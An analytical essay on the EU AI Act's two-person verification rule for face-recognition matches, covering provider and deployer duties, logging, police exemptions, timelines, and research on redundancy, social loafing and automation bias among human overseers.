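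Competence is harder to define. A January 2024 draft, reproduced in Schoenherr's *AI Act draft status 21 January 2024* (2024), described the competence of overseers as including "an adequate level of AI literacy". Somebody with AI literacy would understand that a similarity score is not a probability of guilt, but that is different from being good at telling whether two photographs show the same stranger. Article 14(5) does not mention the second skill, though it is hard to see how a person without it could have the "necessary" competence for this job.

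In 2026 the EU relaxed its general rule on AI literacy. Providers and deployers no longer have to ensure that their staff are sufficiently AI-literate and need only take measures to support the development of AI literacy, as *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* explains. The wording of Article 14(5) did not change, so a deployer cannot use the relaxed rule to excuse an untrained verifier.

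### What the provider builds and what the deployer does

Article 14 is one of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which fall first on the provider. Under Article 14(3), the provider can build human oversight measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. In each case, Article 14(5) requires the measures to "ensure" that nobody acts on an unconfirmed match.

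A provider could build the two-person rule into the system, for example with a screen that withholds the name, or the button that alerts the guards, until two people have confirmed the match from different accounts. Bank software similarly stops a maker from releasing their own payment. The Act also permits a provider to set out the procedure in the instructions for use, but this does little to ensure a second check if one person can carry on without it. A provider that could easily have added a second login may struggle to explain why it relied on the instructions alone.

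The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's duties. The deployer must use the system according to the instructions and assign human oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support they need, though it can still organise its own staff as it chooses. It must also monitor how the system works, and suspend its use if it has reason to think that following the instructions may create a risk of the kind the Act covers. When a system helps to make decisions about people, the deployer must tell them that it is being used, though police follow a separate directive on this.

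Suppose a supermarket chain buys a system that requires two logins before it releases a match. On quiet evenings the store manager confirms matches from his own account and then from the account of a colleague who has gone home. The chain has broken the two-person rule, though the provider has probably met its obligations. If the software had accepted one login and the manual had never mentioned a second, the provider would also bear much of the responsibility.

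The provider must also build in a log. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, the log of a remote biometric identification system must record at least:

- when each use of the system began and ended
- which reference database the system searched
- the input data that led to a match, such as the face from the camera
- who took part in the verification under Article 14(5)

The deployer must keep the logs under its control for at least six months, unless other law, especially on data protection, provides otherwise.

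The log can therefore show that two people took part and when the system was in use. The minimum list does not include what either verifier answered, how long each one looked, or who answered first, so the supermarket manager's check would still leave an adequate record. Under Recital 73, automatically recording the separate verifications could be sufficient. This makes compliance easy, but an inspector with only the minimum log can count the verifiers and learn almost nothing about how well they checked. A provider can record more than the minimum, and a deployer that wants to audit its verifiers will need that extra data.

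### The exemption for police and borders

Systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum are exempt from the requirement for separate verification by two people where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. The only reason given in Recital 73 is "the specificities" of these areas.

The exemption applies only where a law has found the requirement disproportionate, so a police chief cannot invoke it just because a night is busy. Article 14(5) does not specify how detailed that law must be. A country might exempt only urgent cases, such as a search for an abducted child when one officer is on duty, or it might exempt every police search. A court might have to decide whether an exemption that broad is a genuine finding about proportionality or simply a refusal to apply the rule.

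There are practical reasons for some exemption. A rural police station may not have two trained people on duty at night, and a second check on every alert at a busy border post may delay everyone, including the innocent. But the lawmakers justified the rule by the consequences of an incorrect match, which are gravest when the body acting on it can arrest or deport someone. A shop gets no exemption, though it can do less harm by acting on a bad match, such as embarrassing a customer and throwing him out. The Home Office, which the Act does not bind, requires two officers at British ports in the kind of case where an EU country may decide that one is enough.

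Article 14(5) does not require countries to notify the Commission when they adopt an exemption, so the reliable way to find one is to search national law on policing, migration and data protection. Official guidance may not help much. AESIA's guide mentions in one place that Spanish or EU law may lift the requirement, without naming a law that does, and elsewhere refers only to the EU.

Shops, stadiums, broadcasters and private security firms pursuing their own purposes must comply whatever their government decides, because they are outside the four areas. So must public bodies doing other kinds of work, such as a transport authority or a museum. Police, border and asylum authorities must also comply wherever no law has lifted the rule. The exemption depends on what the system is used for, so the same stadium footage may need two verifiers when the club searches it for people who broke club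 rules, and perhaps only one when the police search it for a suspect.

Where the exemption applies, it removes only the need for two separate verifications. The rest of Article 14 still applies, including the duty to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Providers will also find it hard to leave out the two-person function, because a company that sells one product to police forces in several countries and to shopping centres has to be able to switch on the second check.

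### Decisions based on the match alone

Two other provisions of the Act are easily confused with the two-person rule. Article 5(3), for live systems, and Article 26(10), for searches of recorded material, bar police from basing a decision that has an adverse legal effect on a person solely on the system's output.

The two-person rule governs how many people check the match, whereas these provisions govern whether the police have any other evidence. In the Florida case of the copied Facebook photographs, two verifiers would have satisfied Article 14(5), because the software had apparently found the right face. But under Article 26(10) the police could not have arrested the man in the pictures on the match alone. They would have needed evidence connecting him with the messages, and none existed. One officer with a match and a reliable witness might satisfy Article 26(10), but would still breach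 Article 14(5) without a second verifier or an exemption.

Article 26(10) is better read as requiring evidence from outside the comparison, even when two people have confirmed a match. Police could plausibly argue that a confirmed match is no longer the system's output alone, because the verifiers have added human judgement, but the verifiers have only compared the same two pictures again. If their agreement counted as additional evidence, every police force that followed the two-person rule would automatically satisfy Article 26(10), and the bar would matter only to forces exempt from the rule.

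Article 26(10) has no exception for cases where a country finds the bar disproportionate, so it still protects a person where a second verifier is not required. When police use such a system to search recorded material for a particular suspect or convicted person, they must request authorisation, beforehand or within 48 hours, from a judge or from an administrative authority whose decisions a court can review. They need no authorisation for the initial identification of a potential suspect from objective, verifiable facts directly linked to the offence. If the request is refused, the police must stop using the system and delete the personal data linked to that use. They must record each use in the police file and send annual reports to the supervisory authorities. Countries may pass stricter laws.

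The January 2024 draft reproduced by Schoenherr gives the reason for these limits. Searches of recordings were to be targeted and to use "a closed dataset of legally acquired video footage", so that police could not avoid the restrictions on live cameras by recording everybody and searching shortly afterwards.

### When the rule starts, and for which systems

The two-person rule was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the date to 2 December 2027. The regulation came into force on 27 July 2026, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The new date also covers the log and the deployer's duties, including Article 26(10)'s limits on police searches of recordings. Article 5's restrictions on live police use have applied since 2 February 2025.

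*The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* attributes the delay to late technical standards and guidance, and to delays in setting up the national authorities that will enforce the rules.

Under the amended Article 111(2), as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the rules for high-risk systems apply to a system that was on the market or in service before 2 December 2027 only if its design changes significantly from that date on. According to the Omnibus recitals, this exemption covers the system's type and model. If a company lawfully sells the first unit of a camera system in November 2027, it may still sell identical units in 2029 without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design stays the same. A shopping centre could buy one of those units and have one guard confirm its matches indefinitely.

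How long this lasts depends on what counts as a significant change. A recital from the original Act, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, treats the term as equivalent to "substantial modification". The Act defines that as a change which the provider did not foresee in its initial conformity assessment (the process of showing that a system meets the requirements) and which affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. This definition is hard to apply to old systems, because a system that predates the requirements may never have gone through such an assessment. A vendor that replaces its matching algorithm has plausibly made a significant change, but fixing a display fault probably doesn't count as one.

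Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed. AI components of the EU's own large-scale IT systems have until 31 December 2030 if they are in service before 2 August 2027, according to activeMind.legal's *Article 111*. It is slightly perverse that private deployers, who cannot use the exemption for police and borders, may keep running an old system without a second verifier for as long as its design does not change significantly. A deployer that buys a system in 2027 can still ask for the two-person function in the contract, and will need it if the vendor later makes a significant change.

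Standards and guidelines may answer some of the questions that the article leaves open. In December 2025, when AESIA last revised its guide, the European standard on logging, transparency and human oversight, prEN 18229-1, was still under development. The Commission also has to issue guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15, which include the two-person rule and the log, and on Article 26. The Omnibus recitals call for such support to be in place "in due time" but give no date for these guidelines. A deployer that has to choose its procedure before the guidelines appear has good reason to adopt two blind checks, because it would not have to change them if the guidance adopted a weaker reading of "separately".

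## How much a second check can add

Two simultaneous blind checks would satisfy any reading of the AI Act, but a deployer also needs to know how many mistakes the second person will stop. That depends on how good the verifiers are and how they affect each other.

In an invented example, face recognition software proposes 1,000 matches, of which 900 are right and 100 are wrong. Each verifier confirms 20% of the wrong matches and rejects 10% of the right ones.

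### Two careful people

One verifier alone confirms 20 wrong matches and 810 right ones. Suppose a second verifier must also confirm each match, and her errors are independent of his. She wrongly confirms 20% of the 20 wrong matches, which leaves 4, and rejects 10% of the 810 right ones, which leaves 729. One in ten of the software's proposals was wrong. That falls to about one in 40 among the matches a single verifier confirms, and about one in 180 among those both confirm.

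The second check stops 16 wrong matches but also rejects 81 right ones, or about five for each wrong match stopped. The first verifier did much better, stopping 80 wrong matches while rejecting 90 right ones. So the second check is worth having only if confirming a wrong match does more than about five times as much harm as rejecting a right one. That seems plausible if the police will arrest whoever the software identifies, but much less so if they are looking for a lost child and will only walk over and ask her name.

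The economists Sah and Stiglitz (1985) worked out the general version of this trade-off in *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization*. They found that organisations reject more good projects when two reviewers must both approve, and accept more bad ones when either reviewer can approve alone. In the example, 36 wrong matches and 891 right ones would pass if either verifier could confirm a match alone.

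To choose between the two, Sah and Stiglitz looked at split decisions, where one reviewer says yes and the other no. If projects that split the reviewers are worth accepting on average, a second review is pointless, because the organisation should go ahead whatever the second reviewer thinks. The two verifiers in the example would split over 162 right matches and 32 wrong ones, again about five to one.

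A second review is much more useful when many of the proposals are bad. In the Western Australian trial, with perhaps 31 right alerts and 2 wrong ones, two verifiers with these error rates would disagree on almost nine right matches for every wrong one. With the roughly 130 wrong alerts that the Home Office's limit would allow for the same crowd, they would disagree on about seven wrong matches for every right one.

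Sah and Stiglitz assumed that reviewers make errors independently and are no less careful when someone else is also checking. Neither assumption is safe when two people check a machine's proposal.

### When both make the same mistakes

The correlation of two verifiers' errors, written ρ, measures how strongly they tend to go wrong on the same matches. At 0, one verifier's mistake reveals nothing about the other's. At 1, they make exactly the same mistakes. If each wrongly confirms a wrong match with probability p, the chance that both do is

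p² + ρp(1−p)

The first term is the chance for independent verifiers. The second is the extra overlap, or covariance. It equals the correlation multiplied by p(1−p), the variance of a yes-or-no outcome with probability p.

With p = 0.2 and ρ = 0.5, the formula gives 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.12, so 12 of every 100 wrong matches pass, compared with 4 at ρ = 0. The second verifier accepts 20% of all wrong matches but 60% of the ones her colleague accepted. At ρ = 1, she accepts all 20 that her colleague accepted. The three people at Citibank who thought one box was enough were probably close to ρ = 1.

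If the verifiers' wrongful rejections are correlated to the same degree, the price falls too.

| Who checks | Wrong matches confirmed | Right matches confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100 | 900 |
| One verifier | 20 | 810 |
| Two verifiers, independent errors | 4 | 729 |
| Two verifiers, correlation of 0.5 | 12 | about 770 |

The second verifier now stops 8 wrong matches and loses about 40 right ones, still five lost for every one stopped. Both figures are half what they were before, but her salary is the same.

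The figure of 0.5 is invented, but engineers who estimate human error in nuclear plants use something similar. In *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, Yang and Park describe a method with five levels of dependence between one human action and the next, from zero to complete. Under the method's equation for "high" dependence, the chance of a second error after a first is (1 + p)/2. When p = 0.2, that is 60%, the same as with a correlation of 0.5. Face verifiers may be more or less correlated than this. To find out, a deployer would have to give both the same cases with known answers and count how often they fail together.

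A single number also doesn't show where the overlap comes from. *Redundancy in Designs* (Yellman, 2006) divides related failures into those where one failure causes another and those with a common outside cause. Its examples are jet engines, but the distinction fits verifiers well. If both officers are misled by the same resemblance, the cause is outside them. If the second officer confirms because the first did, the first failure has caused the second, and hiding the first answer can prevent only this kind.

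### When each takes less care

Suppose the first verifier relaxes because a colleague will also check, and he confirms 35% of the wrong matches instead of 20%. The second verifier accepts 60% of the wrong matches that reach her. Of 100 wrong matches, 35 get past him and 21 get past both, compared with 20 for one careful verifier working alone.

This can happen even when both verifiers are paying attention. With a correlation of 0.5, the second verifier would accept about 47% of the first verifier's mistakes if her own error rate stayed at 20%. A rise in her error rate to about 29% would be enough to bring that share to 60%.

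If two verifiers each miss a fraction e of the wrong matches and their errors are independent, both miss the same wrong match at a rate of e². One careful person misses 20%, so the pair does no better when e is the square root of 0.2, or about 45%. At that point, each verifier is missing more than twice as many wrong matches as the careful person would. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the break-even rate drops to about 31%. So loafing has to be severe to cancel the benefit of an independent second check, but a moderate amount is enough when the verifiers also share their mistakes.

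A careless pair of reviewers can also look efficient. People who aren't paying attention tend to confirm matches, so they wrongly reject fewer of them, and a manager who counts only completed checks and missed suspects will think the pair is doing well.

### Why a reasonable person looks less

People may take less care in pairs out of habit or boredom, but they can also do so by a perfectly sensible calculation. Checking a match properly costs a verifier time and effort. Looking changes the outcome only if the match is wrong and the partner would have missed it, and then it saves the verifier from a share of the blame. So looking pays if

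w(1−q)sL > c

where w is the chance that the match is wrong, q the chance that the partner catches it, s the verifier's share of the blame, L the loss if a wrong match goes through, and c the cost of looking.

In the example, w is 0.1. If L is 100 and c is 2, looking is worth 0.1 × 1 × 1 × 100 = 10 to a verifier who works alone and takes all the blame (q = 0, s = 1), which is five times c. With a partner who catches 80% of wrong matches and takes half the blame, looking is worth 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 100 = 1, which is half of c. The verifier then stops looking, even though w and L have not changed.

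Most of the drop in the value of looking comes from the partner's reliability, which cuts it from 10 to 2. Sharing the blame then cuts it to 1. A verifier who thinks highly of a colleague therefore has less reason to check carefully than one who doesn't. Conte and Jacobs (1997), in *Redundant systems influences on performance*, started from a similar idea, that people's motivation in a system with backups depends on how reliable they think the other parts are.

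The police officer at the port looks first and faces roughly this calculation. The immigration officer looks last, so nobody will catch his mistakes and q is 0. But if the police officer has been careful, only 20 of the 830 matches that reach the immigration officer are wrong, so w is about 0.024. With half the blame, looking is worth about 1.2 to him, still less than the effort it takes. Each officer has a reason to skip the check if he believes the other is doing it.

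The two verifiers can't both be right to stop looking, because if neither looks, looking is worth 5 to each of them, and one ought to start again. Suppose the check is parallel, a verifier who looks catches 80% of wrong matches, and one who doesn't look simply confirms. The pair could settle into one of two patterns. One verifier might do all the looking, in which case 20 of every 100 wrong matches pass, as with one person. Or each might look some of the time, just often enough that the other gains nothing by looking more or less. With these numbers, each then catches half the wrong matches, and 25 pass. If each bore the full blame for any mistake, two people who shared the looking evenly would let through only about 6.

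In *Redundancy and Reliability*, Cheng (2005) studied this kind of free riding in teams of any size. Each member can lower their chance of missing an error by making more effort, and all of them receive the full punishment if an error gets through. Cheng proved that each member takes less care as the team grows. Whether the whole team gets worse depends on how quickly extra care becomes easier as people relax. If a 1% rise in a person's miss rate reduces the effort needed for a little more care by more than 1%, adding people still helps, because each person relaxes only slightly before the benefit of extra care again matches the effort it takes.

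Suppose a lone verifier misses 20% of errors because that rate balances the effort of checking against the benefit of catching more. If the effort needed to catch one more error falls by 1% for each 1% rise in the miss rate, two verifiers each drift to missing 45%, and together they miss 20%, the same as one person. If it falls by 2%, each misses about 34% and the pair misses 12%. If it falls by less than 1%, the pair does worse than one person.

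These models leave out conscience and professional pride, and many officers would check carefully whatever the calculation showed. The models also assume that verifiers know how often the software is wrong. A verifier who has seen only correct matches for a month may estimate w at well below 0.1, and might then not check carefully even when working alone.

### Sagan's argument that more guards can mean less security

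After the attacks of September 2001, experts urged the US Congress to put more guards on nuclear sites. The political scientist Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, argued that this could backfire. Engineers add backups so that one part can fail safely, but Sagan gave several reasons why the same approach can go wrong, especially with people.

An extra part can make all the others fail. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* quotes a comparison with aircraft engines. Another engine may keep the plane flying if the rest fail, but it may also catch fire and destroy them. Boeing made this kind of calculation when it chose two engines for the 777 instead of three or more. Similarly, an extra guard may be working for terrorists. A second verifier poses less of this risk because a two-person rule prevents her from confirming a match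 alone, though she can wrongly block one.

People also shirk when they know that others are on duty. Engineers can overlook this because their backup parts are usually, in Sagan's words, "unaware of each other's existence". *Redundancy as a Design Principle and an Operating Principle* (Carroll 2004) describes how two American fighter pilots shot down American helicopters over Iraq. The second pilot was meant to confirm the helicopters' identity independently. He couldn't get a clear view and said only that he saw two helicopters, and each pilot assumed that the other had identified them.

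To illustrate how shirking could reduce security, Sagan assumed that one guard is 75% effective and that each added guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that the result depends heavily on how the reduction is calculated, and suggested that each added guard might instead multiply everyone's effectiveness by 0.85. The table shows the results of both versions, counting the force as successful if at least one guard is.

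| Guards | Each guard, Sagan | Whole force, Sagan | Each guard, Bunn | Whole force, Bunn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 60% | 84% | 64% | 87% |
| 3 | 45% | 83% | 54% | 90% |
| 4 | 30% | 76% | 46% | 92% |
| 5 | 15% | 56% | 39% | 92% |
| 6 | 0% | 0% | 33% | 91% |

Under Sagan's assumption, a force of six guards is useless. Bunn found this hard to believe, since many sites employ large numbers of guards and their managers evidently don't think each one is worthless. In Bunn's version, the force's effectiveness rises up to five guards and then declines slowly. If each new guard makes the others only 5% less effective, the force reaches almost 100% and stays there as many more guards are added.

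The second row matters most for a two-person rule, and both versions there favour two people over one. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, who went on to measure shirking in the laboratory, also read Sagan's illustration as favouring crews of two or three in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*. A loss of 15 points would raise the verifiers' error rate in the worked example from 20% to 35%. Two independent verifiers at 35% would let through about 12 wrong matches, still fewer than the 20 that one careful person would let through. Sagan's numbers are a reason not to keep adding approvers, but they don't show that adding a second is a mistake unless the verifiers also share their errors.

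Bunn's larger complaint was that nobody had published data on how strong these effects are, so the shape of the curve was unknown. It could even rise at first. Some American guards said they would probably run from a serious attack because they felt hopelessly outgunned, and Bunn thought a bigger force might stay and fight. Similarly, a verifier may find it easier to reject a match that the head of security wants if a colleague can reject it too.

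He also gave reasons that support Sagan's view. A site that adds guards in a hurry may make its existing guards work longer hours or lower its standards for new ones, and interviews at some American plants suggested that both were happening. A shopping centre could easily do the same. In the worked example, two parallel checks mean 2,000 examinations instead of 1,000, and a sequential check needs only 170 fewer than that. If the same two guards must do these on top of their old duties, each may become less accurate even without loafing.

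Other critics thought that Sagan had overstated the danger, and Yellman said so directly. Apostolakis (2004), in *Redundancy and nuclear security*, considered redundancy of little relevance to guarding nuclear sites, partly, according to Ghaffarzadegan, because of doubts that each guard could do the whole job, as a true backup must. That objection doesn't apply to verifiers, since either of them can stop a wrong match alone. Hoepfer, Saleh and Marais (2009), in *On the value of redundancy subject to common-cause failures*, answered the critics of redundancy in engineering. They found that its value depends on how common shared failures are, the number of backups and their cost, and thought that effort would be better spent on reducing those failures than on deriding backups. The correlation formula supports their view, provided that verifiers keep up their effort, because a pair lets through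 fewer wrong matches than one person at any correlation below 1.

Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* (2008) presents a computer simulation of a security force based on Sagan's ideas. Infiltrators among the guards made the system backfire, while shirking wasted effort and made the infiltration problem worse. Because its assumptions came largely from Sagan, the simulation shows what would follow if he were right about guards, but it doesn't test whether he is.

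Sagan's remaining worry was overcompensation, in which people take bigger risks because they feel protected. He blamed it for the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Managers at the company that made the booster rockets dropped their support for a delay after an official reminded them that a backup seal stood behind the main one. The cold had weakened both seals. In Ghaffarzadegan's simulation, overcompensation alone did not make security backfire, but it left the system easily damaged by infiltration.

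A deployer could make a similar mistake by lowering the software's threshold to catch more wanted people, assuming that a second verifier makes this safe. Two careful, independent verifiers let through 4% of wrong matches. If the lower threshold raises the number of wrong matches from 100 to 500, 20 will pass, as many as one verifier let through at the old threshold. If the verifiers' errors have a correlation of 0.5, an increase to about 167 wrong matches is enough to cancel the benefit.

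## When two people watch the same machine

In 2004 Bunn complained that nobody had published data on how much guards relax when there are more of them. By then, psychologists had begun to measure something similar in students at simulated controls. The students supervise an automated system that is usually right, either alone or with a partner watching at the same time. The researchers count how often somebody checks the system, or how many of its mistakes nobody catches.

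### Pilots and co-pilots

In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka described an experiment with 144 students, who formed 48 one-person and 48 two-person crews. They flew a much simplified aircraft on a computer screen. They mostly concentrated on keeping a symbol over a moving target with a joystick, but they also had to press a button whenever the aircraft passed a marker on the map or a gauge entered its red zone. An automated aid announced these events and recommended what to do. The experimenters told everyone that the map and gauges were always right, and that the aid was good but not perfect.

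In the two-person crews, one student was the pilot and the other the co-pilot. Both were responsible for watching the instruments, but only the pilot pressed the buttons. The co-pilot also had to work through 75 two-digit multiplications, which stood in for a real co-pilot's navigation and radio work.

The aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions, such as reporting a gauge in the red zone when it was not. On average, crews missed 1.85 of the unannounced events and obeyed 3.25 of the wrong instructions. A second person made no significant difference to either number, though Skitka does not give separate averages for one-person and two-person crews. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published the experiment in a journal in 2000 and concluded that teams and people working alone were equally likely to make both kinds of error.

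Obeying a wrong instruction is the closer parallel to confirming a false face match, because in both cases a person goes along with what the machine proposes. The crews obeyed wrong instructions more than half the time, even though the correct reading was on the same screen. If lone students obeyed 54% of the wrong instructions, pairs who checked independently, with either student able to stop the response, would have obeyed about 29%, or 1.8 of the six. With 48 crews of each kind, Skitka's study was very probably large enough to detect a gain of that size, though it could have missed a small one.

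The design may have made the second person less useful than a real verifier would be. The co-pilot had arithmetic to do, and noticing an error helped only if he told the pilot in time. A verifier under a two-person rule votes separately and can stop a match without persuading anyone.

Skitka also tested whether the aid caused the missed events or whether students simply aren't very attentive. In a separate experiment, 80 students worked alone, some with the aid and some without. On the same six events, students who expected the aid to announce them missed 2.44 on average, while students without the aid missed 0.18. Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of 100 events, against 84 for the others.

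In the crew experiment, students obeyed fewer wrong instructions when their training explained that people tend to rely too much on automated aids and described both kinds of error. They obeyed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 among students with ordinary training. Students told that they must verify every instruction obeyed 3.31, which was not a significant improvement. Adding the word "Verify" to each on-screen instruction made no difference either. None of these measures reduced the number of unannounced events that crews missed.

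So a deployer probably gets more from explaining automation bias to its verifiers than from ordering them to be careful. The gain was modest, since the better-trained students still followed 43% of the wrong instructions. The experiment also ended soon after the training, so it does not show whether the lesson would last through months of shifts.

NASA ran a companion study with professional pilots in a flight simulator. According to Skitka, automation bias remained a problem there too. Cymek and colleagues later cited a 2001 paper on aircrews, probably the published account of this simulation, as evidence that teams have no obvious advantage. The simulation is weak evidence for that because every crew had two people, so it could not show whether a crew does better than a pilot flying alone.

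### Checking a chemical plant

Skitka counted errors, so she could not tell whether people in pairs made less effort or tried just as hard and failed. Researchers in Berlin later recorded each person's checks.

In their 2016 experiment, Cymek and colleagues had 36 people, 35 of them students, run a simulated chemical plant, each at a separate computer. Participants had to order chemicals, which required timed arithmetic, and change the coolant. They also supervised an automated system that reported the state of a reaction chamber and proposed actions, such as lowering the temperature. To check a proposal fully, a participant had to click two buttons and read the underlying measurements. The chamber disappeared from the screen after five seconds unless the participant began a check. Each person saw 144 proposals in about 48 minutes.

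Some participants knew they were working alone, while the others believed the person at the next desk was checking the same proposals. The researchers first introduced these partners, then separated them with a partition and told them not to talk. They explained that only the team's performance would count, so if either partner caught an error, both would get credit.

Participants working alone fully checked 112.28 of the 144 proposals on average. Those who believed they had a partner checked 84.56, about a quarter fewer. When the researchers counted a proposal as checked if at least one partner had checked it, the pairs reached 125.00, which was not statistically significantly different from the average for participants working alone.

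Two people each as careful as the lone participants should have done better than that. A lone participant left about 22% of the proposals unchecked. If two such people skip proposals independently, both skip the same one about 4.9% of the time, or on 7 of the 144, so together they check about 137. By the same calculation, two people who each check only 84.56 proposals together check about 120.

| Who was checking | Proposals fully checked, out of 144 |
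|---|---|
| One person alone | 112 |
| One person who believed a partner was also checking | 85 |
| The two partners together | 125 |
| Two people at the lone person's rate, lapsing independently (calculated) | 137 |
| Two people at the partnered rate, lapsing independently (calculated) | 120 |

The partners together did slightly better than they would have if they had lapsed independently at their own rate, so there is no sign that they tended to skip the same proposals. They fell short of 137 because each of them checked less, even though neither could see what the other was doing. In this experiment, knowing that there was another verifier was enough to make people check less, so a blind check does not prevent loafing by itself.

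Pairs left 19 proposals unchecked, 40% fewer than the roughly 32 left by lone participants. The difference was not significant, but with 36 people in all, there were presumably only about nine pairs, too few to distinguish a gain of that size from chance. Cymek and colleagues concluded that loafing can largely cancel the benefit of a second person, though a larger experiment might have found that a useful part of the benefit remains.

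As the session went on, however, lone participants checked slightly more, perhaps because they got quicker at it, while people with partners checked slightly less. The pairs' advantage was clearest in about the first eight minutes and had almost vanished for most of the rest. With only 48 minutes of data, we can only guess whether partners would keep checking less over an eight-hour shift, but the trend is in the wrong direction.

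People who loafed did not report loafing. In a questionnaire afterwards, those with partners felt less solely responsible for the checking, but their ratings of their own motivation and performance did not differ significantly from those of people who had worked alone. A manager who asks paired verifiers whether they still check properly will probably be told that they do.

The automated system in this experiment never made a mistake, so the experiment measured how often people checked it but not how often they caught errors. Two earlier experiments, by Domeinski and colleagues in 2007 and by Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel in 2013, partly fill that gap. According to Cymek and colleagues, people in those experiments who believed they had a partner also checked significantly less, and had a higher risk of missing problems that the automation failed to report. Neither experiment could show whether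 a pair does better than one person, because participants who worked alone checked nearly everything, which left a pair little room to improve.

### Expecting one's own score

Cymek's follow-up, *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), tested a way to stop the loafing. In two experiments, participants did several tasks, including monitoring an automated system that this time sometimes failed. Some worked alone. Others worked with a partner and understood that the researchers would evaluate them only as a team. The rest also had a partner but expected feedback on their own performance.

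Participants evaluated only as a team checked significantly less than those working alone and found 25% fewer failures. Even together, the two partners did no better than one person. Participants who expected individual feedback checked about as much as people working alone and found about as many failures, and their pairs did better than a single person.

The easier failures are to find, the more of a partner's value a 25% loss from loafing cancels. Suppose a person working alone finds eight failures in nine. With the loss, each partner finds six in nine and misses three. If the two miss failures independently, both miss the same failure one time in nine, so the pair finds eight in nine, the same as one person alone. If a person alone found only half, each partner would find 37.5% and the pair about 61%, so the second person would still be worth having.

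Individual feedback removes the reason for loafing, because a verifier with her own score is marked down for a missed error even if her partner caught it. Looking is normally worth the effort when w(1−q)sL > c. With individual scores, the partner's reliability q and the shared blame s drop out, leaving wL > c. Her incentive to look is then the same as if she worked alone, provided that a bad score troubles her as much as a mistake that gets through.

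Participants in the 2018 experiments were to receive feedback at the end, so it cannot have taught them to check better during the task. Expecting feedback was enough to improve their checking. This makes the remedy easy to apply, though verifiers who never receive a score will presumably stop expecting one.

For a deployer, the practical lesson is to score each verifier separately. Suppose a shopping centre tests two guards on ten wrong matches, and one rejects nine while the other rejects three of the same nine. Together they have stopped nine out of ten, and a manager who looks only at that figure will be pleased with both. When the better guard goes on holiday and is replaced by someone like the weaker one, the new pair will stop about half.

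A target for the whole desk, such as a maximum number of false matches acted on per month, recreates the condition in which the Berlin participants loafed, because a colleague's catch counts as much as the verifier's own. The individual score should also count correct matches that the verifier rejected as errors, or she can get a perfect record by turning everything down. The system has to record her answer before she can learn her partner's, since otherwise a copied answer will earn her as good a score as one she reached herself.

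### Groups that discuss the machine's advice

Participants in the Berlin experiments could not talk to each other, but two port officers can, and a deployer might hope that discussion would make up for some loafing. Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, tested how groups handle advice from a machine.

They recruited people online to predict whether real criminal defendants from Florida had reoffended within two years. Participants read a short profile of each defendant, including age, race, previous offences and the current charge. They also saw the prediction of COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts have used to assess the risk of reoffending. After some practice cases with feedback, 93 people decided six cases alone. The other 233 formed 92 groups of two or three, who discussed each case in a chat window until they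 agreed. Each correct answer earned a bonus of 40 cents.

The groups were right 57.8% of the time and the individuals 55.3%, a difference that could easily be chance. But the groups followed the program more often, in 73% of cases against 60%. When the program was wrong, the groups followed it 68% of the time and the individuals 53%. When it was right, the groups rejected its advice 24% of the time and the individuals 37%. The program was right on only about 57% of the cases the researchers had prepared, so following it more often helped the groups about as much as it hurt them.

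If two verifiers had each followed the wrong advice 53% of the time, with independent errors, and the decision had needed both of them, only about 28% of the wrong advice would have gone through. Groups that discussed the decision followed the wrong advice 68% of the time. Part of the reason is that a group had to give an answer, whereas under a two-person rule a disagreement blocks the match. Some groups seem to have settled their disagreements by deferring to the machine. One participant wrote in the chat, "Well I guess since we can't agree, let's just go with the machine."

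Face recognition software always proposes a match, so verifiers who let it settle their disagreements will always confirm. The EU rule forbids this by requiring both people to confirm, but an officer in doubt may still give way when a colleague points out that the similarity score is high, and the log will then show two confirmations. That is a practical reason to read "separately" as forbidding discussion until both have answered, whichever reading a court would adopt.

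Groups did have some advantages. Individuals were 14 percentage points less accurate on Black defendants than on White ones, while the gap for groups was 1.8 points. Groups were also more confident than individuals when they rejected wrong advice. Groups whose members had different habits of judgement relied less on the program but were no more accurate.

These were anonymous strangers predicting something that even the program could barely predict. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) studied professional child-protection workers in an American county, where teams of about five meet each weekday morning to decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. For a randomly chosen set of families, the researchers gave the teams a risk score from 1 to 20 that an algorithm had calculated from past welfare records. The teams could ignore the score, but they looked at it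 in at least 73% of decisions.

The trial covered 4,681 cases. Hospital admissions for injury were 21% lower among children whose cases came with a score, although the teams investigated about the same share of families as before. Among children who would have received the highest possible score, those whom teams without the algorithm chose not to investigate later suffered well above average harm. When the teams could see the score, the top-scoring children they chose not to investigate fared about as well as the average child. The teams had apparently learned something useful from the algorithm and still overruled it at the right moments, although that last comparison is only weakly significant.

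The trial had no workers deciding alone, so it cannot show that teamwork caused the benefit. The benefit appeared somewhat greater in larger teams, but Grimon and Mills could not distinguish that difference from chance.

The child-protection teams also had information that the algorithm didn't, an advantage face verifiers usually lack. The agency had deliberately limited the algorithm to past records, while the workers knew what the caller had just reported, so they could have a reason to disagree with the score. Two verifiers who see only the pair of pictures the software has already compared are closer to Chiang's groups, who had little to go on beyond the profile and the prediction.

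### Students, professionals and real consequences

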